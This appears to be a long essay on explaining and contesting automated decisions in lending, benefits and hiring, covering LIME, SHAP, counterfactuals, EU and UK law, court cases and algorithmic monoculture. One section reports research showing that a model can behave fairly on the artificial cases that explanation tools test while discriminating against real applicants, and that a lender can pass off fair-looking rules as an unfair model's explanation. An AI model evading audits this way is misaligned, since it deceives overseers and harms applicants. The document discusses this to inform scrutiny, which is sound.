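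These are good results for someone checking a model before using it, but a rejected applicant sees one explanation of one decision and has little to compare it with. LIME's formula may also fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model's behaviour changes sharply even among very similar cases. They suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user, which a lender could do in its letters.

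### Dividing the points between features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's score as the payoff.

Suppose a typical applicant scores 100. Low income alone would cost her 30 points and high debt alone would cost her 10, but having both costs 60, because each makes the other more dangerous. How much of the 60 belongs to income depends on which feature one counts first. If income comes first, it takes 30 points and debt takes the remaining 30. If debt comes first, it takes 10 and income takes 50. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

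income: (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40

debt: (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20

With more features, the method averages over every possible order. For feature i among M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the last bracket is the change in score from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, both fractions are one half. With twenty features, there are more than half a million such sets for each feature, so software usually approximates the sum.

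Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score among the features meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not shrink if the model changes to give it more influence. The proof does not specify how to calculate the score "without" a feature. SHAP does this by averaging over other people's values for that feature. For convenience, it often assumes that the features are independent, so the average may include a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. For a plain scorecard, this assumption makes SHAP equivalent to comparing the applicant with the average applicant, one of the methods that American regulators accept.

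People can easily misread the result. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 65. The applicant with low income and high debt has 40 points, so she is 25 short. She discovers that the debt on file belongs to somebody else. Correcting the record would raise her score to 70 and get her the loan, because low income alone takes off only 30 points. But SHAP attributes only 20 of her lost points to debt, so she could wrongly conclude that the correction would leave her 5 short. Low income and high debt together take off an extra 20 points, which she would regain by fixing either one, and SHAP splits those points between the two.

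### The smallest change that flips the result

A counterfactual such as "Had your debt been normal, we would have approved the loan" would have served her better. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. Under their definition, only the named variables change.

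Software usually finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to an applicant's details that would change the result. This requires a way to compare different kinds of change, such as £1,000 of income and a year in the same job. Wachter and her co-authors did not settle on one, and thought that several varied counterfactuals might often be more useful than the nearest one. They wanted institutions to provide counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not, so that people could understand it, contest it or do better next time.

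A lender can provide counterfactuals without revealing how its model works. They are also exact, unlike LIME's formula, since anyone with access to the model can run the altered case and see whether it is approved. But a counterfactual describes only the model. An applicant may have to change jobs to raise her income to £45,000, and a new job may make the model less likely to approve her.

### Explanations that conflict or conceal

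When different methods explain the same prediction, they often disagree about which features mattered. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent of the data scientists they interviewed said they had run into it in their daily work. That figure does not measure how often the problem occurs. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. SHAP and the counterfactual about debt gave different impressions of the same refusal, but both described the model correctly. An applicant will probably receive only one explanation and never learn that another would have emphasised different features.

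*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This could be worthwhile if it makes the model itself simpler around each applicant. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so a lender that pursued agreement for its own sake might only remove disagreement that would have been a useful warning.

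A developer can also mislead people deliberately. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a model could produce unbiased results on those cases while discriminating against real applicants. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that an institution could present a simple, fair-looking set of rules as the explanation of an unfair model. Newer software may resist these particular tricks.

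Bordt and colleagues (2022) were concerned about who chooses the explanation. When a lender and an applicant have opposing interests, the lender picks the method and its settings, and an outsider will struggle to prove that a different choice was right. An auditor who can run the model on real applicants' records is in a much stronger position than one who has only the lender's explanations.

### An error somewhere nearby

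Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME and counterfactuals do not give an applicant enough to overturn a refusal, even if the lender is honest and its explanation is accurate. Their argument depends on distinguishing three versions of the decision. In the ideal version, d*, the lender lends to exactly the people who will repay. Nobody can know in advance who will repay, so in the second version, d(x), the lender sets a threshold τ and aims to lend when the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features, p(x), is above it. The actual decision, d̂(x̃), uses the model's estimate of that probability and the features on file.

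If the lender's approval threshold τ is 0.7 and 80 per cent of people with an applicant's true features repay, the lender should approve her by its own standard. If the model estimates 0.6, the lender will refuse her. That refusal is "epistemically contestable", meaning wrong given what her features justify. It is also "normatively contestable" if she would in fact have repaid. A refusal can be epistemically contestable without being normatively contestable, because she might have been one of the 20 per cent who default. Freiesleben and colleagues add two much weaker complaints, which concern people with similar features.

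| Complaint | What it means | What can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative | The decision does not match whether she would repay: d̂(x̃) ≠ d* | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic | The decision does not match what her true features justify: d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for some similar set of features | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with common sense |
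| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for some similar set of features | A LIME formula that conflicts with common sense |

(Anchors is a method that finds a few conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same result for similar cases.)

Their most striking example uses a public set of 1,000 German credit records and a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Most people expect a larger request to be harder to approve. If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be accepting 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344. The researchers picked the refusal with the closest counterfactual, from a tree they had let grow without limit, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

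A small mathematical example proves the point. Let x be an applicant's only feature, running from 0 to 1, and let x also be her true probability of repaying. The threshold is 0.5. The model estimates

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise.

An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal, which is correct. At 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52 and the model would approve her, which is wrong. The counterfactual "you would have got the loan at 0.26" is therefore true and reveals a genuine error, but the error is in the approval that she didn't get. (The paper uses 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5 and the model still refuses.)

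LIME does no better for an applicant at 0.6. It finds the formula 2 − 2x, which fits the model perfectly but suggests that a higher x makes repayment less likely, when it actually makes repayment more likely. The lender is still right to approve her, because the model's estimate of 0.8 and the true value of 0.6 are both above the threshold. It would also be right about everyone within 0.1 of her. When LIME's formula fits less well, the applicant may not even be able to infer that the model is inaccurate. Her common sense can also be wrong, since a lender may have a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

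The logic is sound, but I would not let the lender in the German example off so easily.

If the model would approve the applicant for asking for 38 more, a reviewer has good reason to look at her file again. Most models make errors somewhere, so Freiesleben and colleagues call such conflicts a very weak signal, but an error so close to her own request is more suspicious than one far from it.

### What should reverse a refusal

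Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make a lender change its mind by its own standards. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the applicant. Another is an error in the data, as in the benefit claimant's case. To use this kind of evidence, people need to see the data on file and run the model with corrected values, which the paper calls "what-if" access.

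What-if access would give the benefit claimant a counterfactual that, together with her bank statement, could overturn the refusal. The paper's argument against counterfactuals therefore shows only that they are weak evidence alone, and they can still be an essential part of a strong case.

The remaining kind is "overruling evidence", meaning facts that the model could not consider. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given her submitted answers but become unreasonable once the school sees the drafts. South Africa's ban on new evidence at appeal prevented this kind of challenge.

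The paper offers a theorem in support of overruling evidence. Under the theorem, a lender that knows the true probabilities will, on average, make no more wrong decisions after taking extra facts into account. As stated, this is guaranteed only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and 72 per cent of a group repay. The lender approves everyone and is wrong in 28 per cent of cases. A new fact then divides the group into equal halves, with repayment rates of 60 and 84 per cent. The lender now refuses the first half, wrongly in 60 per cent of cases, and approves the second, wrongly in 16 per cent. Its overall error rate rises from 28 to 38 per cent.

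The lender is still better off by its own standard. Its threshold of 0.7 implies that it considers a bad loan worse than a lost customer, and bad loans have fallen from 28 to 8 per cent of the group. The lender therefore has a good reason to consider new facts, but the theorem does not guarantee fewer mistaken refusals.

The lender has no formula for weighing facts its model never used, so the applicant has to persuade someone that they matter. Training several models and reading people's submissions also costs money. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an institution should automate a decision if it can't support challenges to it. That standard seems right for a disability benefit but rather demanding for a small loan.

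### What a counterfactual can support

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination, where counterfactuals can be most useful. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejects. The smallest change that would have got him hired is another year of experience, but the model would also have hired him if he had been white, with everything else the same. They argue that he should be able to rely on this second fact even though it is not the smallest change. It concerns his own rejection rather than an error in a nearby case, and an employer that is not allowed to consider race has no acceptable answer to it.

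Software that looks for helpful advice will leave out counterfactuals that change a barred characteristic such as race, because nobody can act on them. Checking for them separately takes work, because characteristics may matter only in combination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten barred characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations to try. The test also misses proxies, so a model that never receives an applicant's race will pass even if her postcode has much the same effect.

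Counterfactuals can also show people which other facts to raise. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The likely link between his diet and fatigue is a lack of iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that has left him with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is overruling evidence, and he can see from the counterfactual that it matters if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

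Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that case workers cost money and leave open how much spending is acceptable. Their proposal is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The main difference is that Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an explanation justifies reversing a decision, not just reviewing it, though an applicant who has only a letter needs to get the review first.

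### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should make important decisions with models that people can read, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her objections, as Leonelli (2026) summarises them in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, are that later explanations are unstable, are often unfaithful to the model, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability. Even Lundberg and Lee, who developed the SHAP method for explaining predictions, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

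On the German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a short decision tree was more accurate than a long one, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. The tree with at most three questions was right in 73.0 per cent of test cases, and the tree with up to sixteen was right in 68.0 per cent. The short tree wrongly refused 7.1 per cent of creditworthy applicants and the long one 26.4 per cent. But the long tree was meant to illustrate a model that fits its training data too closely, and a lender that approved everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. A well-built complex model might be more accurate than both trees. A benefit office applying an income limit would lose no accuracy by using a readable model, but a lender might, and one that wants to use a complex model should have to show how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

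A readable model can still be wrong about people. The short tree refused one applicant because of the status of a current account and a loan term of more than 31.5 months. Those were its actual reasons, but the applicant was a good credit risk. The advantage of the short tree is that wrongly refused applicants can see what to dispute, but only if the institution lets them see the model. Idaho disclosed its care-budget formula only when the ACLU sued.

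Leonelli goes further than Rudin and claims that explanations computed afterwards can't support a genuine challenge, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. On this view, a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation made by a different system. The warning is fair for a decision letter that contains only such an explanation, but the general claim is too strong. LIME fits its formula to the model's own outputs and can measure the misfit, and exact Shapley values add up to the model's score. A claimant who reruns the benefit software with her true income and gets a grant has a strong challenge, whether or not she understands the code.

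Leonelli's point about instability is harder to answer. Two nearly identical applicants may receive the same decision with very different explanations, and neither would know that the explanations differed.

Leonelli proposes instead building the reasoning in beforehand. Experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the legal conditions for a benefit with probabilities linking them. A language model would process the claimant's file and estimate whether each condition holds, and the network would calculate how likely she is to qualify. In an illustrative case, the language model's output is that the claimant is unemployed, but it is inconclusive on whether she has an income. The network detects the mismatch and has the language model recheck the income evidence. The second check finds no income, and the network puts the probability that she is eligible at 0.87. The claimant could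 then challenge the finding on a particular condition, such as her contribution record.

Leonelli acknowledges that the proposal still has serious problems. The language model may misread the file, and a badly designed network would produce orderly records that look more authoritative than they should. Someone must also decide whether a probability of 0.87 is enough, when the legal test is normally whether the claimant meets the conditions. Some people are unemployed and do receive regular payments, so a system that repeats its questions whenever the facts look odd may make the file more consistent but less accurate, although the record would show that the question had been repeated.

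## Legal rights to an explanation and to human review

In the European Union, the main law that can require an institution to explain a refusal is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions that use personal data, whether they are made by a machine-learning model or a simple income check.

### An explanation in the wrong part of the law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing a benefit or a loan would normally qualify. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

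There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

That list does not include an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) comes closer by letting people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that set out its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

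In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi soon replied that it would not. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in a non-binding recital. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also read the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" as a general account of how a system works, which an organisation could write before it had decided anyone's case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and, at a minimum, help her use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

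On the narrow reading, the benefit office could tell its claimant that the software adds up the payments into her account and compares the total with 2,000. This is true, but it would not help her find the payment that the software counted twice. She could still get the figure of 2,150, because Article 15 also gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. She would then have to work out for herself which item in the file had made her claim fail, which is easy when the software uses one income figure but very hard when it uses hundreds of features.

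### Who made the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed the dispute in two cases about credit. In the first, a lender refused credit to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose which facts it used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

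If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ a proper explanation. SCHUFA, which understood the score, would have had no decision to explain, and the lender that made the decision would not normally know what went into the score.

The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit". The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

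In the same judgment, the CJEU treated Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", so a public office that automates a decision without an exception breaks the law even if nobody objects. The court also held that legislation authorising automated decisions must provide for human intervention and a chance to challenge the result. This matters for benefit offices, which would usually rely on legislation, because Article 22 itself includes these safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent.

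The ruling's reach within a single institution is less clear. If a program recommends refusals and an official almost always agrees, the CJEU's reasoning seems to make the recommendation the decision. But the judges were worried about a gap between two companies, which does not arise when one office has both the program and the file. The claimant may not need the ruling. Rijo notes that European regulators require human involvement to be more than "a token review", so rubber-stamping does not take a decision outside Article 22. The claimant would still have to prove that the official was rubber-stamping.

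### The customer with very good credit

The second case concerned what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her a score that implied her credit was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

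So the explanation could hardly have been the actual reason for the decision. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the information was false, and it appointed an expert to say what information CK needed. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert said Dun & Bradstreet should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. If the stated rule did not reproduce those scores, it could not be the real one. But the list of scores would contain other people's data.

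In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which largely settled the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The operative part of the ruling, reproduced in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

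According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

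The words "actually applied" make this a right to know the real basis for the decision. The invented letter about the benefit claimant's job and rent would violate it, however reasonable it sounded. But the right does not help people tell whether an explanation gives the real basis. CK could see that something was wrong because she had been refused despite a very good score. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a low score with a plausible explanation, she would have had no reason to object.

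The requirement to be concise is sensible, but it makes this problem worse, because a short, readable account is the easiest kind to invent. Few customers could use everything on the expert's list, but a company would find that list much harder to fake. The best answer is probably to give the customer the short account and the regulator the formula and the data, so that somebody can check the account against them. The GDPR already lets regulators demand any information they need for their work, though they may not have time to check a refusal over a €10 phone contract.

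Getting an explanation can also take a long time. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment, and the Vienna authorities then declined to enforce that ruling. Even without a dispute, an organisation has a month to answer a request under Article 15 and can take two more if the request is complex. A claimant with a month to appeal might have to do so before she receives the explanation.

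### Uber's drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers. More than 170 drivers in France had complained through a human rights group, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours or drivers accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A suspected driver could lose access to the app, and so lose his income from Uber, without anyone reviewing the case. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension. The authority found that software had permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

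Uber disputes part of this. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removal. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) also reports Uber's statement that it dropped the policies years ago.

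Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The 825 million euro fine is about 1.85 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

The authority condemned the company because flagged drivers lost income without a person intervening first. For this finding, it did not need to establish whether any driver had cheated. As PPC Land points out, the GDPR does not forbid a company to score or remove its drivers. The fine does not compensate any of the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a separate claim for damages.

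Human review and explanation depend on each other here. For example, Uber's software might flag a driver for a suspected needless detour. If Uber tells him which trip was flagged, he can show that the road was closed, information the software may not have had. If Uber doesn't tell him, he can ask for a human reviewer but has nothing to tell her, and she will be looking at the same route and map the software used.

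In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority wanted reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when necessary. In April 2026 it published a further draft on explanations and reported a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention. A company that waits for people to ask can therefore comply with the rule and still review few cases.

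### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. The new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would make clear that they may do so even when a human could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the case against Uber would have looked different under that text. Article 22 does not seem to have changed so far, since Rijo, writing in October 2026, still sets out the original version and uses the past tense to describe the Commission's attempt to change its meaning.

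Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a company can now rely on its own "legitimate interests", where EU law would require a contract, legislation or consent. The company must tell people about its automated decisions and let them contest a decision before a human. The firm warns that the new rules would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in Britain.

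For a benefit claimant, the change makes little difference, since legislation can authorise the office's software in the EU too. It matters more for people dealing with private companies. The British safeguards mostly take effect once the person objects, so they depend heavily on what she has learned about the decision. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would help her learn more, but British courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after the end of 2020. A company could therefore argue in Britain that a general description of its system is enough, which leaves the question roughly where it was in 2017.

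### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills one gap in the GDPR. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation even if a human made the decision, as long as the human based it on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. The Act's list of such systems includes ones that assess people for public benefits, credit, jobs or asylum. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

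The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*).

This wording is weaker than the CJEU's in that it has no equivalent of "actually applied". A letter can be clear and meaningful to its reader and still be untrue. A court could well read the wording as requiring a true explanation, since an invented ground is not an element of the decision taken. Until a court does, a deployer might try to give an explanation that is only plausible. The deployer may not even know whether it is true. For example, a bank that buys a scoring model from another company owes the explanation under Article 86, but the seller understands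 the model, much as in the SCHUFA case.

Like Rudin, Douglas distrusts methods such as LIME and wants institutions that fully automate decisions to use only models simple enough to read. A LIME formula that fits the model badly could pass for a clear and meaningful explanation under Article 86. The counterfactuals the CJEU suggested would avoid that problem.

According to the Act's recitals, software that only carries out rules written by people is also not an AI system. Article 86 would therefore probably not cover Robodebt's averaging, one of the worst cases so far, or the invented benefit office's income check. The GDPR covers both AI systems and rule-based software.

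The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, on remedies, and was originally due to apply from August 2026. However, the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and an organisation could argue that no system does until the postponed rules take effect. People would be unwise to rely on the right before December 2027.

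### What courts have made governments disclose

Public authorities also have duties under national administrative law, some of which go further than the GDPR. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* draws together a 2026 comparative study in which lawyers from several countries answered a questionnaire and worked through hypothetical cases. In every country studied, an authority that uses an algorithm still has to be transparent about it, but what a court can order varies widely.

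France has treated the source code of government algorithms as a public document since 2016. French authorities must tell people when they have used automated processing to decide their case, and must give them the system's rules if they ask. French courts have not accepted trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information where the algorithm affects a person's rights, whereas the CJEU leaves a regulator or court to weigh secrecy against those rights in each case. Italian courts also treat algorithms as administrative documents. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court upheld the right of Civio, a non-profit, to see the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for help with electricity bills.

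Source code is strong evidence because programmers wrote it before the decision, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit a particular refusal. Any programmer who read the Colorado code could have found the caseworkers' question about begging. But a claimant needs more than the code, since a correct rule still gives the wrong answer when the income on file is wrong. Dutch courts come closer to meeting this need by requiring authorities to disclose the data and assumptions behind a decision, including the inputs the algorithm used for that person. With the rule and her own inputs, she could repeat the calculation and check whether the stated reason produces the result.

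Germany has limited the problem in another way since 2017, by allowing fully automated administrative decisions only where the law leaves no discretion. A reviewer can then work out the one correct answer, and a persuasive letter about the claimant's job and rent would not change it. The rule does not protect people whose cases involve discretion if an official simply adopts a program's recommendation.

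Article 24 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Ferrari Zumbini reports that these rights remain theoretical against public authorities. No citizen is known to have gone to court and obtained information about an algorithm that a public authority used, so it is unclear whether a Chinese court would require the actual reason for a decision or accept a plausible account.

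## What changes when one model replaces many officials

If one lender turns a borrower down, she can apply to another without having to persuade a court or a regulator that the refusal was wrong. The next lender may decide differently, but this helps her only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

### Five lenders or one model

Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sound applicants, and a mistake by one lender makes a mistake by another no more likely. The chance that all five refuse the same sound applicant is

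0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If all five run the same model on the same data, it is 1 in 10.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If 100,000 such applicants each apply to all five, the lenders will make about 50,000 mistaken refusals, whether they share a model or decide independently. When their errors are independent, those refusals are spread across about 41,000 people, nearly all of whom get a loan from another of the five. With a shared model, the same 10,000 people are refused by all five and get no loan.

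Real lenders fall between these extremes because they see much the same information. Suppose 5 per cent of sound applicants have somebody else's debt on their credit report, so every lender refuses them. Each lender also wrongly refuses some of the other sound applicants, independently of the other lenders, which brings its error rate to 10 per cent. The chance that all five lenders wrongly refuse a sound applicant is then almost exactly 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times what it would be if all their errors were independent. Five lenders with five different models can therefore offer very little protection if they buy the same faulty report.

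Variation between lenders also helps people who should not get a loan. If each lender independently approves 10 per cent of unsound applicants by mistake, an unsound applicant who tries five lenders has a 41 per cent chance of getting a loan. A benefit claimant can apply to only one office, so her second chance is the appeal. If the office wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sound claims and a reviewer independently misses 10 per cent of those errors, 1 sound claimant in 100 will be wrongly refused twice. If the reviewer relies on the same model that refused the claim, that could rise to 1 in 10.

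### Whether the wrong lies in the exclusion

Kyle Behm was rejected for one job after another. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention his case as an example of what people fear from "monoculture", where every decision-maker uses the same algorithm.

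In the best-known account of the problem, a 2022 article about "algorithmic leviathans", the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that it is wrong to shut someone out everywhere, but that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a wrong. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing her staff badly, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues her own interests efficiently. They could complain if she had promised to use other criteria or had rejected them because of their race, but the complaint would be about the broken promise or the discrimination.

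When many employers use the same tool, it can exclude someone from a large part of working life, and Creel and Hellman think this needs a justification. The exclusion has some justification if the tool finds good workers, though perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe, and it has none if the tool relies on an accident in its training data.

Creel and Hellman's argument seems right for employers and lenders, who are mostly free to choose whom they deal with. It does not apply to a benefit office, and they limit it to fields without specific criteria for the decision. Legislation specifies whom the office must pay, so even one refusal on an irrelevant ground wrongs the claimant.

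Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture need not exclude more people. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If nothing is known about the rankings, each applicant has a one in three chance of being that person either way. An applicant rejected by one firm may also be the runner-up, in which case the next firm hires them using the same ranking.

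The reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm hires everyone above a set score, more people will succeed under a variety of algorithms, because more jobs are then available. They think this is unrealistic for employment, but it is much closer to how lenders work. Most benefits are similar, since giving a benefit to one person does not prevent another from getting it. The objection about exclusion is therefore stronger for loans and benefits than for jobs, the example both sides mostly discuss.

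### How a better tool can give worse results

A shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

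In an example with invented numbers, Ann would be worth 100 to either of two firms, Ben 20 and Carol nothing. Each firm has its own assessor, who ranks the three correctly 80 per cent of the time and in reverse order otherwise. A vendor offers both firms a tool that ranks the three correctly 87 per cent of the time and also reverses the order when it is wrong.

If both firms buy the tool, they hire Ann and Ben when it is right and Carol and Ben when it is wrong, so they miss Ann 13 per cent of the time. If they keep their own assessors, they miss her only when both assessors are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time.

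| Choice | Average value of the person each firm hires |
| --- | --- |
| Both keep their own assessors | 54.8 |
| Only one buys the tool | 59.4 for the buyer, 52.4 for the other firm |
| Both buy the tool | 53.5 |

Each firm does better by buying the tool, whatever the other firm does, but if both buy it, both end up worse off than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions on the rankings, there is a tool more accurate than the firms' own assessors that has this effect, however good those assessors are. A tool that is accurate enough will still do better than the assessors, even when both firms use it.

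The loss in the example is small, and later work suggests that this is typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one shared algorithm could average the scores of many others. In their simulations, this did slightly better than letting each firm use its own algorithm, though they doubt that anyone would pay to collect the separate information. Even with averaging, a person rejected by the shared algorithm would be rejected by every firm that uses it.

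### How much the errors overlap

Systems that share training data tend to fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing data reliably made outcomes more alike. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for social groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss the effect. Building systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects.

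*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) reports that systems already in use tended to fail on the same cases, and that improving the models mostly did not change this. Some cases are hard, and the models' failures on skin images partly matched dermatologists' mistakes, but this explained only part of the overlap.

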